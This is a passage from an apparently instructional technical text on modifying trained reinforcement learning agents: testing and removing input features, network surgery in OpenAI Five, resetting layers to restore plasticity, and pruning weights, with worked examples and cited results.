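$$R=c+\sum_i w_i\,c\,b_i.$$

Each product $c\,b_i$ is a separate component, so the value function still splits into a sum and the engineer can still give each behaviour its own critic output. But the old outputs, trained on $b_i$ alone, need retraining. The gate also works poorly for a model that is rarely correct, because such a model receives almost no reward for good behaviour.

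## Removing input features

A misleading or useless input can harm an agent even when the reward is sound. The input may come from an unreliable sensor, be left over from an earlier version of the task, or only happen to correlate with something that matters. Before removing it, the engineer needs to find out whether the trained agent uses it and whether any agent could do the task without it.

### Testing what an input contributes

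The test that takes the least compute is to hold the input constant, usually at its mean, while the trained agent runs as usual. If its return stays the same over many episodes, the agent probably makes little use of the input.

Another test is shuffling, also called permutation importance. The engineer replaces each value of the input with one recorded at some other moment. The input keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the current state. Its importance is the drop in score:

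$$PI_k=\text{score}_{\text{original}}-\text{score}_{\text{input }k\text{ shuffled}}.$$

Shuffling an input disturbs the network more than holding it at its mean. If an input has variance $\sigma^2$ and enters a unit with weight $w$, holding it at its mean changes the unit's sum by $w^2\sigma^2$ in mean square, and shuffling it changes the sum by $2w^2\sigma^2$. One input's shuffling score is therefore not comparable with another input's score from the constant test.

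The engineer can also run both tests on recorded states and count how often the agent's preferred action changes. This is faster than running new episodes, but it misses small errors that build up. A robot that steers slightly wrong at every step can end up far from its path.

Training a new agent without the input takes more compute than the constant and shuffling tests, but it shows whether the task requires the input. The other two tests show only whether this particular agent relies on it.

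### Why the tests can disagree

An input can look unimportant when another input carries the same information. Suppose a robot has two identical distance sensors and its network averages their readings. Holding one sensor at its mean causes half the error of holding both, and a quarter of the mean squared error, so each sensor looks much less important than the pair. Random forests and other models have the same problem, and *Random Forest Autoencoders for Guided Representation Learning* (2025) describes a remedy. When the procedure tests one feature, it also replaces other features with random values, each with a probability proportional to its correlation with the tested feature. Otherwise, every feature in a correlated group could score zero.

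Correlation can also make an input look too important. Shuffling one of several related inputs creates combinations that never occur, such as a high speed and an unchanging position. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains that this tests a model far from its training data. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) warns of misleading scores for the same reason, especially when one feature is calculated from others. A drop in return may then come from the strange combination and not from the missing information. Replacing an input with a constant can cause the same problem, because a yes-or-no input with a mean of 0.3 never takes that value.

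Some inputs, like some reward components, matter only in rare states. Suppose a cliff sensor prevents a loss of 100 in one episode out of 500. Without it, the mean return falls by 0.2. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, the mean of 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.3, so the drop is easy to miss. The engineer should test such an input separately on episodes where it takes unusual values.

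Other inputs matter only to the critic. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes an OpenAI robot hand whose policy network received 54 numbers. The value network received those 54 plus another 424, including exact positions and velocities from the simulator. Holding the extra inputs constant does not change how the hand moves, because a finished policy acts without its critic. Removing them could still make further training worse, as the missing time-at-rest input had spoiled the landing predictions in Lunar Lander.

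A new training run isn't a perfect test of whether a task requires an input either, because a poor result may come from the learning method. *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation* (2025) compares ways of training a simulated humanoid without its velocity inputs. With the same amount of training, an earlier method reached an average maximum reward of 1,428 and the paper's own method reached 4,410. An engineer who tried only the earlier method might have concluded that the task requires velocity inputs.

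### Adding an input leaves the agent unchanged

Engineers can add an input to a trained network without changing what the agent does. Suppose the first layer computes $y=Wx+b$. Berner and colleagues extended its weight matrix with zeros,

$$\hat W=[\,W\;\;0\,],$$

so that the new input at first contributes nothing. The sum $y$ stays the same for every state of the game, and so does everything the network calculates from it. This is a function-preserving change.

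The new weights can still learn because the gradient for a weight is the error signal at its unit multiplied by the input, which is generally not zero even when the weight is zero. Berner and colleagues used this method to give OpenAI Five three timers for events in the game, such as the appearance of neutral creatures.

A similar method adds units to an ordinary hidden layer. The new units get random incoming weights, so that they differ from one another, and zero outgoing weights, so that they don't affect the next layer at first. This did not work for doubling the LSTM, because LSTM units feed back into each other. Zero weights would have kept the new units identical, and ordinary random weights would have disrupted the old ones. The team instead used small random weights, at the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's skill.

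### Removing an input usually changes the agent

If input $k$ always has the value $c$, its contribution to the layer is the constant $W_kc$. The engineer can delete the input and add this amount to the bias:

$$b'=b+W_kc.$$

The network's output is then unchanged. If the input varies, the same step leaves an error of $W_k(x_k-c)$. The mean squared error is smallest when $c$ is the input's mean.

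For example, a unit with weights $W=(2,-1,0.5)$, bias $b=1$ and inputs $x=(1,2,4)$ outputs $2-2+2+1=3$. The third input has a mean of 3, so an engineer who deletes it raises the bias to $1+0.5\times3=2.5$. The output becomes $2-2+2.5=2.5$. The error, $3-2.5=0.5$, is the deleted input's weight, 0.5, times its deviation from its mean, $4-3=1$.

Besides a constant input, an engineer can safely delete an input whose weights are all zero or one that can be calculated from the other inputs with a linear formula. If the third input in the example is always twice the second, the engineer can delete the third input and add twice its weight to the second weight, which changes from −1 to 0. The output is still $2\times1+0\times2+1=3$.

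This suggests a better approximation than the mean for correlated inputs. The engineer fits a linear regression that predicts the unwanted input from the remaining ones, then moves the unwanted input's weight onto them in proportion to the regression coefficients. Only the part the regression can't predict is lost. If the regression explains a share $R^2$ of the input's variance, the typical error is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the error from using the mean.

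Later layers can shrink or amplify an error in the first layer, and an LSTM can carry it from one step to the next. A small first-layer error therefore doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, so the engineer has to test the altered agent over whole episodes.

Removing an input feature from stored experience is easier than adding one. An engineer can delete a feature from every transition in a replay buffer, but can add a new one only if the old transitions contain enough information to calculate it.

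### Deprecated observations in OpenAI Five

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI often left unwanted inputs in place because their method ruled out most removals. Their agent kept receiving some "deprecated" observations, which the team set to constants.

The team first gave the network one categorical input as an ordinary number, to save engineering work. They later added a better version, an embedding, which is a learned vector for each possible value. Their tools could not remove the old input, so the agent kept both. Other inputs were left over from an early version of the agent that played one-on-one. The team thought these were probably obsolete but did not test this.

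The same paper's list of successful changes nevertheless includes removals of obsolete observations on two dates:

| Date of the change | Parameters before | Parameters after | Net fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2018 | 156,811,805 | 156,286,925 | 524,880 |
| November 7, 2018 | 156,286,867 | 156,221,309 | 65,558 |

Each change also added an observation, so these are net figures. An entry for August 2018 also lists the removal of "cheating" observations, but the parameter count rose in that change.

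Berner and colleagues don't explain how these removals fit with the limits of their tools. The inputs may already have been constant, or the team may have accepted a small change in play. They did use approximate methods when an exact match was impossible. Their list leaves out changes that they reverted because training failed, so these removals were not reverted for that reason.

OpenAI Five also had a reason to avoid approximate removal, one that many agents don't share. It played 20 percent of its training games against older versions of itself, and the team had to convert all of those versions to the new set of inputs. Because the older versions no longer learned, any that played worse after conversion would have stayed worse and been less useful as opponents.

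When a constant replaces an old input, the choice of constant matters. OpenAI Five normalised each input by subtracting a running mean of all the data so far and dividing by a running standard deviation. If the constant is the old mean, the normalised value is zero and stays there. Any other constant gradually shifts the running mean and changes the normalised value, so the agent's behaviour can drift even if its weights stay fixed. For example, a constant two standard deviations above the old mean has a normalised value of 2 at first, but only about 0.8 once it makes up half of all the data.

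A normalised value of zero also gives the input's weights no gradient, so they stay roughly as they were. If someone switches the input on again, the agent may react to it in the old way. Deleting the weights prevents this.

### Finding the parameters that depend on an input

In a network with thousands of inputs, an engineer first has to find the weights for each one. In *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated this search for OpenAI Five. Their method names every input, maps each one to the parameters it interacts with, and does the same for the altered network. Comparing the two maps shows which weights to copy, move or reinitialise.

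They built the maps in two ways. In the gradient method, the program sets one input to 1 and all others to 0, then calculates the gradient of some cost $C$. For the weight from input $a$ to unit $b$ in the first layer, with activation function $f$,

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w_{a,b}}=\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_b}\,f'\,x_a.$$

This is zero unless $a$ is the active input, so the non-zero gradients mark that input's weights.

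The Boolean method passes sets of input names through the network instead of numbers. When a weight acts on a value, the program adds the value's names to the weight's set and passes them on. When two values combine, the result has the names of both. One pass traces every input. The method took about 38 seconds on OpenAI Five, compared with 908 seconds for the gradient method.

The gradient method also misses links when a gradient happens to be zero. With unsuitable starting weights or pooling layers, it found only 0.52 or 49.42 percent of the links. It found all of them with strictly positive starting weights and average pooling instead of maximum pooling. The Boolean method found all of them without these adjustments.

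Neither method can separate individual inputs after a fully connected layer has mixed them, but both can track groups of inputs that pass through separate parts of the network before joining. If an unwanted input has its own encoder and is now constant, the encoder's output is constant too, so the engineer can delete the encoder and add its contribution to the next layer's bias.

Raiman and colleagues tested the methods by adding 12 features per hero to the agent that had played the world champions, and could transfer 98.68 percent of its parameters automatically. They did not test removing features. The maps show only where an input enters the calculation, not how much it affects the result, so an engineer who wants to remove an input still has to measure its effect.

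### Training a network without the input to imitate the old one

If an input varies and the agent uses it, the engineer can build a new network without that input and train it to imitate the old agent. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* used imitation to change its network without losing weeks or months of training.

The old network is the teacher and the new one is the student. The student controls the simulated hand. In the states the student reaches, training reduces the squared difference between the two networks' value predictions and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. Because the student chooses the actions, its mistakes lead it into unfamiliar states, where it learns what the teacher would do.

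The students came very close to their teachers' performance, and the project's best policies came from this method. It works for any network change that keeps the same available actions. The team describes changes such as adding or resizing a layer, but reports no case of a student with fewer inputs. The method doesn't require both networks to have the same inputs, so it should also work for removing inputs if the remaining ones contain enough information.

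If they don't, the student can at best learn an average. Let $x$ be the inputs that both networks receive and $z$ the one that only the teacher receives. When training minimises the divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's, the best possible student is

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid x,z)\mid x\big].$$

For example, a teacher might use an obstacle sensor to pass an obstacle on the free side. If each side is free half the time, a student without the sensor will choose each side half the time, so it will hit the obstacle in half of its attempts. Reinforcement learning after the imitation phase could teach the student something better, such as slowing down or taking another route.

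However, further training can't restore the missing information. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that when one set of sensor readings is a degraded version of another, no policy using the degraded set can have a lower risk than the best policy using the full set. The best policies for the two sets can have equal risk only if some optimal policy doesn't need the lost information. Memory may reduce the loss in practice. For example, an agent that no longer receives its speed can estimate it from two successive positions. The paper therefore recommends measuring the loss by experiment instead of comparing lists of sensors.

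The proof compares optimal policies, but a trained agent's policy is rarely optimal. Removing an input can therefore improve performance in practice if that input was misleading the agent.

### A misleading input in Pong

This happened in the video game Pong, where the agent must return a ball with its paddle. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a short delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured a 99.6 percent correlation between the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. An agent can therefore play well by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

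The researchers discovered this with agents that have readable inputs. Their system finds the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as vertical distances. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree. In Pong, the tree compared the positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

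They then made the opponent's paddle invisible while it continued to play. Agents trained on the ordinary game, including standard agents that learn from the screen image, dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision, had marked both paddles and the ball. This looks sensible for Pong, but the maps could not show that the agents were using the opponent's paddle in place of the ball.

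When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs, the resulting agents could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible paddle. The original agents relied on the opponent's position, but the task did not require it. If an agent fails without an input but a new agent trained without that input succeeds, the original agent has probably learned a shortcut.

The corrected agents had their own training runs of 20 million frames, with three runs for each type of agent. The experiment is therefore good evidence for leaving out a misleading input, but it doesn't show that an engineer can remove one from an agent that already depends on it. A run without the opponent took less than six hours, so there was little reason to repair an old agent.

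In a larger project, an engineer could try the regression method first. A correlation of 99.6 percent means that predicting the paddle's position from the ball's would leave an error of about 9 percent of the position's standard deviation. Moving the paddle's weights onto the ball might preserve most of the agent's play and make it follow the ball. Delfosse and colleagues did not test this. They also measured the correlation during random play, so an engineer would have to measure it again with the trained agent. The method needs inputs that are positions or distances, so it can't be used directly on an agent that learns from pixels.

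The researchers also found a solution that leaves the input in place. Agents given an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball did not rely on the opponent either. Removing the input is the stronger safeguard, because the agent then has no access to the opponent's position.

### Finding the inputs a task needs

Many tasks include inputs that an agent can do without. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identified such inputs by pruning weights. They trained an agent, deleted the 20 percent of its weights closest to zero, reset the others to their initial values and trained it again. After several rounds, some inputs had no weights left.

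Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, reached full performance with 11 of its 22 inputs, and the four-legged Ant did so with 22 of 28. In Cart-Pole, where a cart balances a pole, pruning removed the cart's position and velocity and left the pole's angle and angular velocity. The cart's position may still matter in rare cases, because the standard task ends when the cart leaves its track.

In a maze with patrolling enemies, pruning also removed the image pixels for places the enemies could never reach. A dense network trained on the remaining pixels learned as fast as one trained on the whole image, so learning equally fast without the deleted pixels did not require a sparse network.

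An important input can have small weights. Common initialisation methods give smaller weights to layers with many inputs, so pruning removes more from those layers regardless of how useful their inputs are. Vischer and colleagues found that, with Kaiming initialisation, dividing the input layer's initial weights by ten made the selection more reliable. Weights also depend on units. A distance in metres needs a weight a thousand times smaller than the same distance in kilometres, so the engineer should normalise inputs before comparing their weights.

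Each round of pruning restarts training from the initial weights, so the experiments show which inputs a new agent needs. An existing Walker2D agent might fall over if an engineer deleted the other 11 inputs at once.

Newer methods are meant to select features more accurately or with fewer training runs. *Nonconvex Regularization for Feature Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant features toward zero. The common L1 penalty, which is proportional to a weight's absolute size, also shrinks useful weights, which biases the value estimates. The paper's nonconvex penalty is designed to avoid this bias. The test task has only 20 states, with up to 1,000 irrelevant features added, a much simpler setting than value estimation with a deep network.

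*Where to Intervene* (2025) selects actions rather than inputs. After selection, it masks the unwanted actions and keeps the trained network, because starting again with a smaller one would waste the training already done. The equivalent for inputs is to hold each unwanted input at its mean.

An engineer who expects to change sensors later can train one policy to work with many sets of sensors. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) describes such a policy for controlling fluid flow. A second network receives the sensor positions and generates the policy's weights for that layout. The engineer can then compare layouts without training a new policy for each one, but must design the agent this way from the start.

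## Resetting layers and pruning weights

Engineers know what each reward component and input represents, but not what most of the network's weights represent. Even with a sound reward and useful inputs, an agent may stop improving because its network has become worse at learning. Resetting part of the network can restore its ability to learn. Pruning makes the network smaller, and in some experiments it also improved the agent's performance.

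### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms behind it: units that always output zero, growing weights, and a fall in feature rank, roughly the number of independent features the network computes. These don't always occur together, so an engineer should check for more than one.

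Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If that happens in every state, the unit contributes nothing and receives no gradient, so its own weights stop changing. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, find such units with a score:

$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}.$$

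Here $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ for input $x$, and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. The score is the unit's average absolute output divided by the average for its layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at most a threshold $\tau$. For example, four units with average absolute outputs of 2, 1.5, 0.46 and 0.04 have a layer average of 1, so these numbers are also their scores. At $\tau=0.1$, only the last unit is dormant.

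A unit with a low score may matter only in rare states, so the sample of states used to score units should include some close to failure.

To measure a hidden layer's rank, the engineer records its outputs in many states, arranges them in a matrix and counts the singular values above a threshold. Two units whose outputs are always proportional add at most one to this count. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) track the count in the critic, along with the share of dormant units and the size of the gradients. Gradients that shrink toward zero while the agent still plays badly are another warning sign.

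These measurements are indirect, but Sokar and colleagues also directly tested whether a network could still learn. They took a network with many dormant units from a deep Q-network (DQN) agent and trained it to reproduce the outputs of a better agent. A new network with random weights improved steadily on this task, while the old one got worse. An engineer can run the same comparison on a copy of a suspect network without changing the agent.

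Dormant units appear to arise mainly because the training targets keep changing. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell. When they periodically shuffled the labels, the number jumped at each shuffle. Agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games still developed dormant units, so changing data can't be the whole explanation. More gradient updates per step of experience also produced more dormant units. A repair that changes the critic's targets, such as a new component weight, could therefore create more dormant units, though the researchers did not test this.

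### Resetting the last layers

A network can also learn too much from its first experiences. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using SAC on a simulated four-legged robot. They collected 100 transitions, updated the agent 100,000 times on them, and then trained it normally. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

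In a second test on the same robot, an agent trained with nine updates per step performed badly. A new agent with random weights was then given the first agent's replay buffer, and it quickly approached the best possible performance. The stored data was therefore good enough, and the old network had failed to learn from it. The same test is useful for any off-policy agent that has stopped improving. If a new network trained on the old buffer does no better, a reset is unlikely to help.

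"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes periodically giving an agent's last layers new random weights while keeping the replay buffer. The method also resets the matching layers in the slowly updated copies of the critic, then resumes ordinary training. The paper tests it on SPR, an agent for Atari games, on SAC, and on DrQ, which learns to control simulated robots from images.

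| Agent | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The scores are interquartile means over 26 games for SPR and over sets of control tasks for the others. On SPR's scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Resets raised SPR's score in 18 games and lowered it in eight, including Pong, where it fell from 2.1 to −9.0.

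The benefit depends heavily on the replay ratio, which is the number of gradient updates per step of experience. These are the results for SAC with one-step targets:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Resets seem to have hurt performance at one update per step, although the confidence intervals overlap. The likely reason is that the network had too few updates to relearn between resets. With 200,000 steps between resets, a network gets 200,000 updates at a replay ratio of 1 and 6.4 million at a ratio of 32. A network trained with fewer updates also has less overfitting for a reset to remove. If an agent makes few updates per step, it is therefore better to look for other faults before resetting anything.

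How many layers to reset depends on how hard the features are to relearn. Resetting SPR's whole network noticeably lowered its performance, because its early layers hold much of what it has learned about Atari games. SAC receives positions and speeds directly, so all of its layers could be reset without a similar drop. Nikishin and colleagues recommend starting with the last one to three layers. In DrQ, resetting the critic mattered more than resetting the actor.

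They recommend three to ten resets over a training run. In their tests the first reset helped most, and on some tasks it was enough. This matters for a repair, because an engineer would rather reset the agent once than repeatedly. Common methods against overfitting did not work as substitutes for resets. Penalising large weights lowered SAC's score from 501 to 412, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered it to 219.

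A reset can also help when the critic has settled on a wrong solution. In a task where a cart must swing a pole upright for a rare reward, DrQ made no progress even though about 2 percent of the episodes in its buffer reached the goal. With resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy from the same kind of data. The agent had already found the reward, so more exploration would not have solved the problem.

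### The fall in performance after a reset

After its output layer is reset, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value chooses almost at random at first, because the reset layer predicts roughly zero for every action. In a simulated running task where resets brought no benefit, SAC's performance dropped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps.

That recovery took 96,000 updates, because the agent made 32 updates in each of the 3,000 steps. At one update per step, that many updates would take 96,000 steps of experience.

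The replay buffer lets the agent recover after a reset. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. DrQ's buffer kept only the latest 100,000 transitions, but this was enough because they included good play from before the reset. The new layers could learn from those transitions before the agent could play well again.

An on-policy agent has much less to help it recover, because it depends on fresh data and the reset has ruined the policy that collects it. For example, a walking robot that now falls immediately will collect only data about falling. What the agent had learned survives only in the layers that weren't reset and in the saved copy of the old network. Nikishin and colleagues describe an earlier method, ITER, which resets an on-policy agent's whole network and trains the new one to imitate the old. The OpenAI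 robot-hand team used imitation similarly to change its network. The new network copies the old one's behaviour, including its flaws, but doesn't inherit its dormant units.

Nikishin and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the drop in performance after a reset, but tested neither. The first is to train the new layers on stored data for a while before the agent acts again. As in their experiment with 100 transitions, though, many updates on a small buffer can cause the overfitting that the reset is meant to fix. The second is to mix the old and new agents' actions for a time after the reset.

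An engineer with a robot in use can avoid the drop in performance after a reset altogether by resetting a copy of the agent. The old agent keeps running the robot and adding data to the replay buffer while the copy trains, and the copy replaces it once it performs better in tests. This takes extra computing, and the copy's critic may give wrong value estimates for actions that the old agent never tries.

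### Recycling dormant units

A gentler option is to reset only the units that do nothing. The method of Sokar and colleagues, called ReDo, works like this:

1. At fixed intervals, calculate every unit's score on a batch of stored data.
2. Give each dormant unit new random incoming weights.
3. Set its outgoing weights to zero.
4. Continue ordinary training.

If $\tau=0$, the recycled units contributed nothing on the sampled states, so the network's output on those states stays the same. Training can then learn to use the new features, as with the units that Berner and colleagues added to OpenAI Five. If $\tau$ is small but positive, the output changes slightly.

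Sokar and colleagues got better results with $\tau=0.1$ than with 0 or 0.025, so strictly preserving the network's function did not work best. On 17 Atari games, using a DQN agent with a replay ratio of 1, they compared ReDo with periodically resetting the second-to-last layer and with penalising large weights. ReDo beat both alternatives, which performed about equally well. On two simulated robots controlled by SAC, ReDo was the only one of the three that didn't lower performance.

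Resetting the wrong units can do far more damage than the dormant ones were causing. In another test, a preset share of units was recycled every 1,000 steps, with the share falling from 10 percent to zero. Performance collapsed when the units were chosen at random or were the most active ones.

Doubling or quadrupling the network's width left the percentage of dormant units about the same and raised scores only slightly. ReDo didn't remove every dormant unit, and its threshold needs tuning for each agent.

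### Resets in newer architectures

Most of these experiments used network designs that are now outdated. Newer designs include layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs, and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Both help a network stay able to learn. SimBa (2024) combines them with normalised observations.

Ma and colleagues tested whether SimBa still needs resets by training two off-policy algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on the hardest tasks in a standard set of simulated robots, such as a running humanoid and a running dog. At the default size of about 4.5 million parameters, SimBa kept its plasticity throughout training. At about 109 million parameters, more and more of the critic's units became dormant and its gradients collapsed late in training. Resets improved performance significantly at that size.

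Resets did not help a network of the same large size if the researchers had randomly deleted a share of its weights before training. They may have harmed it slightly. The actor networks lost little plasticity at any size, so it makes sense to examine the critic first.

Some modern agents don't need resets, while others still benefit from them, depending on the network's size and design. The evidence for this dates from 2025 and comes from simulated robots. Current architectures may not have solved the problem, since researchers were still proposing new remedies in 2026, including *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) and *SingularClip* (2026). Measuring dormancy, rank and gradient size takes little time and is a better guide to whether an agent needs resets than the name of its architecture.

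### Pruning by magnitude

Pruning usually deletes the weights closest to zero. To prune a share $S$ of a layer, the engineer sorts its weights by absolute value and sets the smallest share $S$ to zero. Multiplying the weights by a mask of ones and zeros at every later training step keeps the deleted weights at zero.

Small weights can still determine which action an agent takes. Suppose the last hidden layer outputs $h=(2,1,4)$, and each action's value is a weighted sum of these three numbers.

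| Action | Weights | Value | Weights after pruning | Value after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.0, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.9, 1.0, −0.05 | 2.6 | 0.9, 1.0, 0 | 2.8 |

Deleting the two smallest of the six weights changes the preferred action from A to B. Each deleted weight is at most a tenth the size of the largest weight, but both multiply the largest feature, and one raises the value of A while the other lowers the value of B.

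The correction for deleted inputs works here too. If the third feature averages 4, the engineer can add $0.1\times4=0.4$ to A's bias and $-0.05\times4=-0.2$ to B's. This restores both values exactly in this state, though other states can still have an error.

Deleting whole units makes the weight matrix smaller, but deleting single weights leaves its shape unchanged, so the network may run no faster on ordinary hardware.

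The timing of pruning matters more than the rule for choosing which weights to delete. If the engineer prunes before or during training, the rest of training can adjust the remaining weights to compensate. A finished agent's remaining weights were trained to work with the deleted ones, so good results from earlier pruning don't show that a finished agent would still perform well after the same pruning.

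### Pruning before training

Ma and colleagues deleted weights at random once, before training began, and kept the same mask throughout. They deleted a larger share from larger layers. The share that a fully connected layer keeps is proportional to

$$\frac{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}}},$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of units it connects. This is 1/64 for a layer that connects 128 units to 128, and 1/256 for one that connects 512 to 512, so the smaller layer keeps four times the share.

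The experiments covered every level of sparsity, the share of weights deleted, from 10 to 90 percent. The network with 109 million parameters improved as sparsity rose, with returns up to 40 percent higher than without pruning on tasks such as the walking humanoid. The default network improved a little at low sparsity and did much worse at high sparsity. At 90 percent sparsity, the large network still has about 11 million trainable weights, more than twice as many as the whole default network.

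Because the weights were deleted at random, the gain can't have come from removing bad ones. Ma and colleagues found that large sparse networks had higher-rank features, fewer dormant units, and less interference between gradients from different data points. These results are a good reason to consider a sparse network when starting a new agent, but they don't show which weights to delete from an old one.

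The arrangement of the connections can matter as well as their number. In *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davelouis, Martin and Bowling (2025) tested DQN agents with several masks that each removed 91 percent of the hidden layer's connections. When the hidden weights were random and frozen, a mask that linked units only to neighbouring pixels performed worst in a small version of Breakout and best in a small version of Space Invaders. The ranking of the masks also changed when the hidden weights were trained.

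### Pruning during training

Gradual magnitude pruning periodically deletes a few of the smallest weights from a full network until it reaches the planned sparsity. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (2024) applies this to DQN and Rainbow, two agents that choose actions by their estimated values. Pruning improved performance, and larger networks gained more. Ma and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they applied random masks to actor-critic agents, so part of the gain may come from sparsity itself rather than from which weights are removed.

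Guenter and Sideris (2025), in *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, let training decide which units to delete. They multiply each unit's output by a random switch that is on with probability $\theta$. At every step they sample the switches, train the smaller network that remains, and adjust each $\theta$. Let $C_1$ be the expected loss with the unit on and $C_0$ the expected loss with it off. In the simplest version, the change in $\theta$ is

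$$\eta\,\big[(C_0-C_1)-\log(1/g)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $g$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The probability rises only if the unit lowers the loss by more than $\log(1/g)$, which is about 0.105 for $g=0.9$. Once $\theta$ is close to zero, the program deletes the unit for good.

They applied the method to SAC agents with an extra network that learns useful features by predicting the next observation. On simulated robots, the agents' networks shrank to as little as 40 percent of their initial size with little loss in performance. Agents pruned from large networks also did better than agents of similar size trained in the usual way. But every unit in these agents learned while its neighbours were switching on and off, so the remaining units were already trained to work without them, unlike the units of an ordinary trained agent.

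### Pruning a finished agent

The closest evidence on removing parts of a working agent concerns dormant units. While a DQN agent was training, Sokar and colleagues deleted every unit they found to be dormant, and the agent's performance did not change. Dormant units also tended to stay dormant. Deleting them is therefore a fairly safe way to shrink a network, but it doesn't restore plasticity, because the agent has no more working units than before. Recycling them is better if the agent will keep learning.

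For active weights the evidence is much thinner. The pruning experiments of Vischer and colleagues don't help here, because they restarted training after every round. An engineer who wants to prune a finished agent has to rely on small steps and repeated tests:

1. Save the agent and record its outputs in a varied sample of states, including states close to failure.
2. Delete a small share of the weights, such as 5 percent, and correct the biases.
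3. Count how often the preferred action changes, and run whole episodes.
4. Train the remaining weights with the mask in place until performance recovers.
5. Repeat the process, and go back to the last good version if performance doesn't recover.

This additional training is called fine-tuning. An off-policy agent can fine-tune on its replay buffer, and any agent can fine-tune by learning to imitate its unpruned version. The 5 percent is only a cautious starting point, since none of these experiments measured how many weights a finished agent can lose.

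### The robustness theorem

One theorem does apply to a network whose weights are already fixed. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, consider an attacker who shifts each of an agent's observations by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The robustness gap is the difference between the agent's ordinary return and its return under the worst such attack. They prove that

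$$\text{gap}\le\alpha\,c\,\tilde L\,\varepsilon .$$

Here $\alpha$ depends on the discount factor and the largest possible reward, and $c$ depends on the type of policy. The number $\tilde L$ is an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. It is the product of one factor per layer, each calculated from the absolute values of that layer's weights. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any factor, so pruning can't raise the bound.

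The proof assumes a feedforward network and a policy that either chooses from a list of actions or adds random noise of fixed size to a continuous action. It covers deleting individual weights without further training. Fine-tuning can make the remaining weights larger, which raises the bound again.

The title overstates what the theorem proves, because reducing an upper bound on the worst case doesn't necessarily improve the worst case itself. If two ReLU units both receive the input $x$ with weight 1, and the output sums them with weights 1 and −0.9, the output is $0.1x$ for positive $x$. Pruning the −0.9, the smallest weight in magnitude, changes the output to $x$. This makes the network ten times as sensitive to its input, even though the bound $\tilde L$ falls from about 1.90 to 1.41. Pedley and colleagues do note that a sharper estimate of sensitivity, based on the network's gradients,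 can rise after pruning.

The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, as in their experiments, $\alpha$ is 19,802 times the largest reward $R_{\max}$. No return can be further from zero than $100R_{\max}$, so the gap can never exceed $200R_{\max}$. The bound is below $200R_{\max}$ only if $c\tilde L\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. For their Hopper agent, a simulated one-legged robot, $\tilde L$ would have to be below about 0.03, which means the controller's output would barely respond to its input and could hardly keep the robot upright.

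Robustness also doesn't imply skill. If an engineer deletes every weight, the agent acts the same way whatever it observes, so no attack on its observations can make it worse, but it is useless. Pedley and colleagues account for this with a second bound, on the loss of ordinary performance. This bound is proportional to the length of the vector of deleted weights times the policy's sensitivity to changes in its weights. The magnitude rule makes that vector as short as possible for a given number of deletions, which is an argument for the rule. But the bound contains the same large factor $\alpha$, so an engineer can't use it to decide how much is safe to delete.

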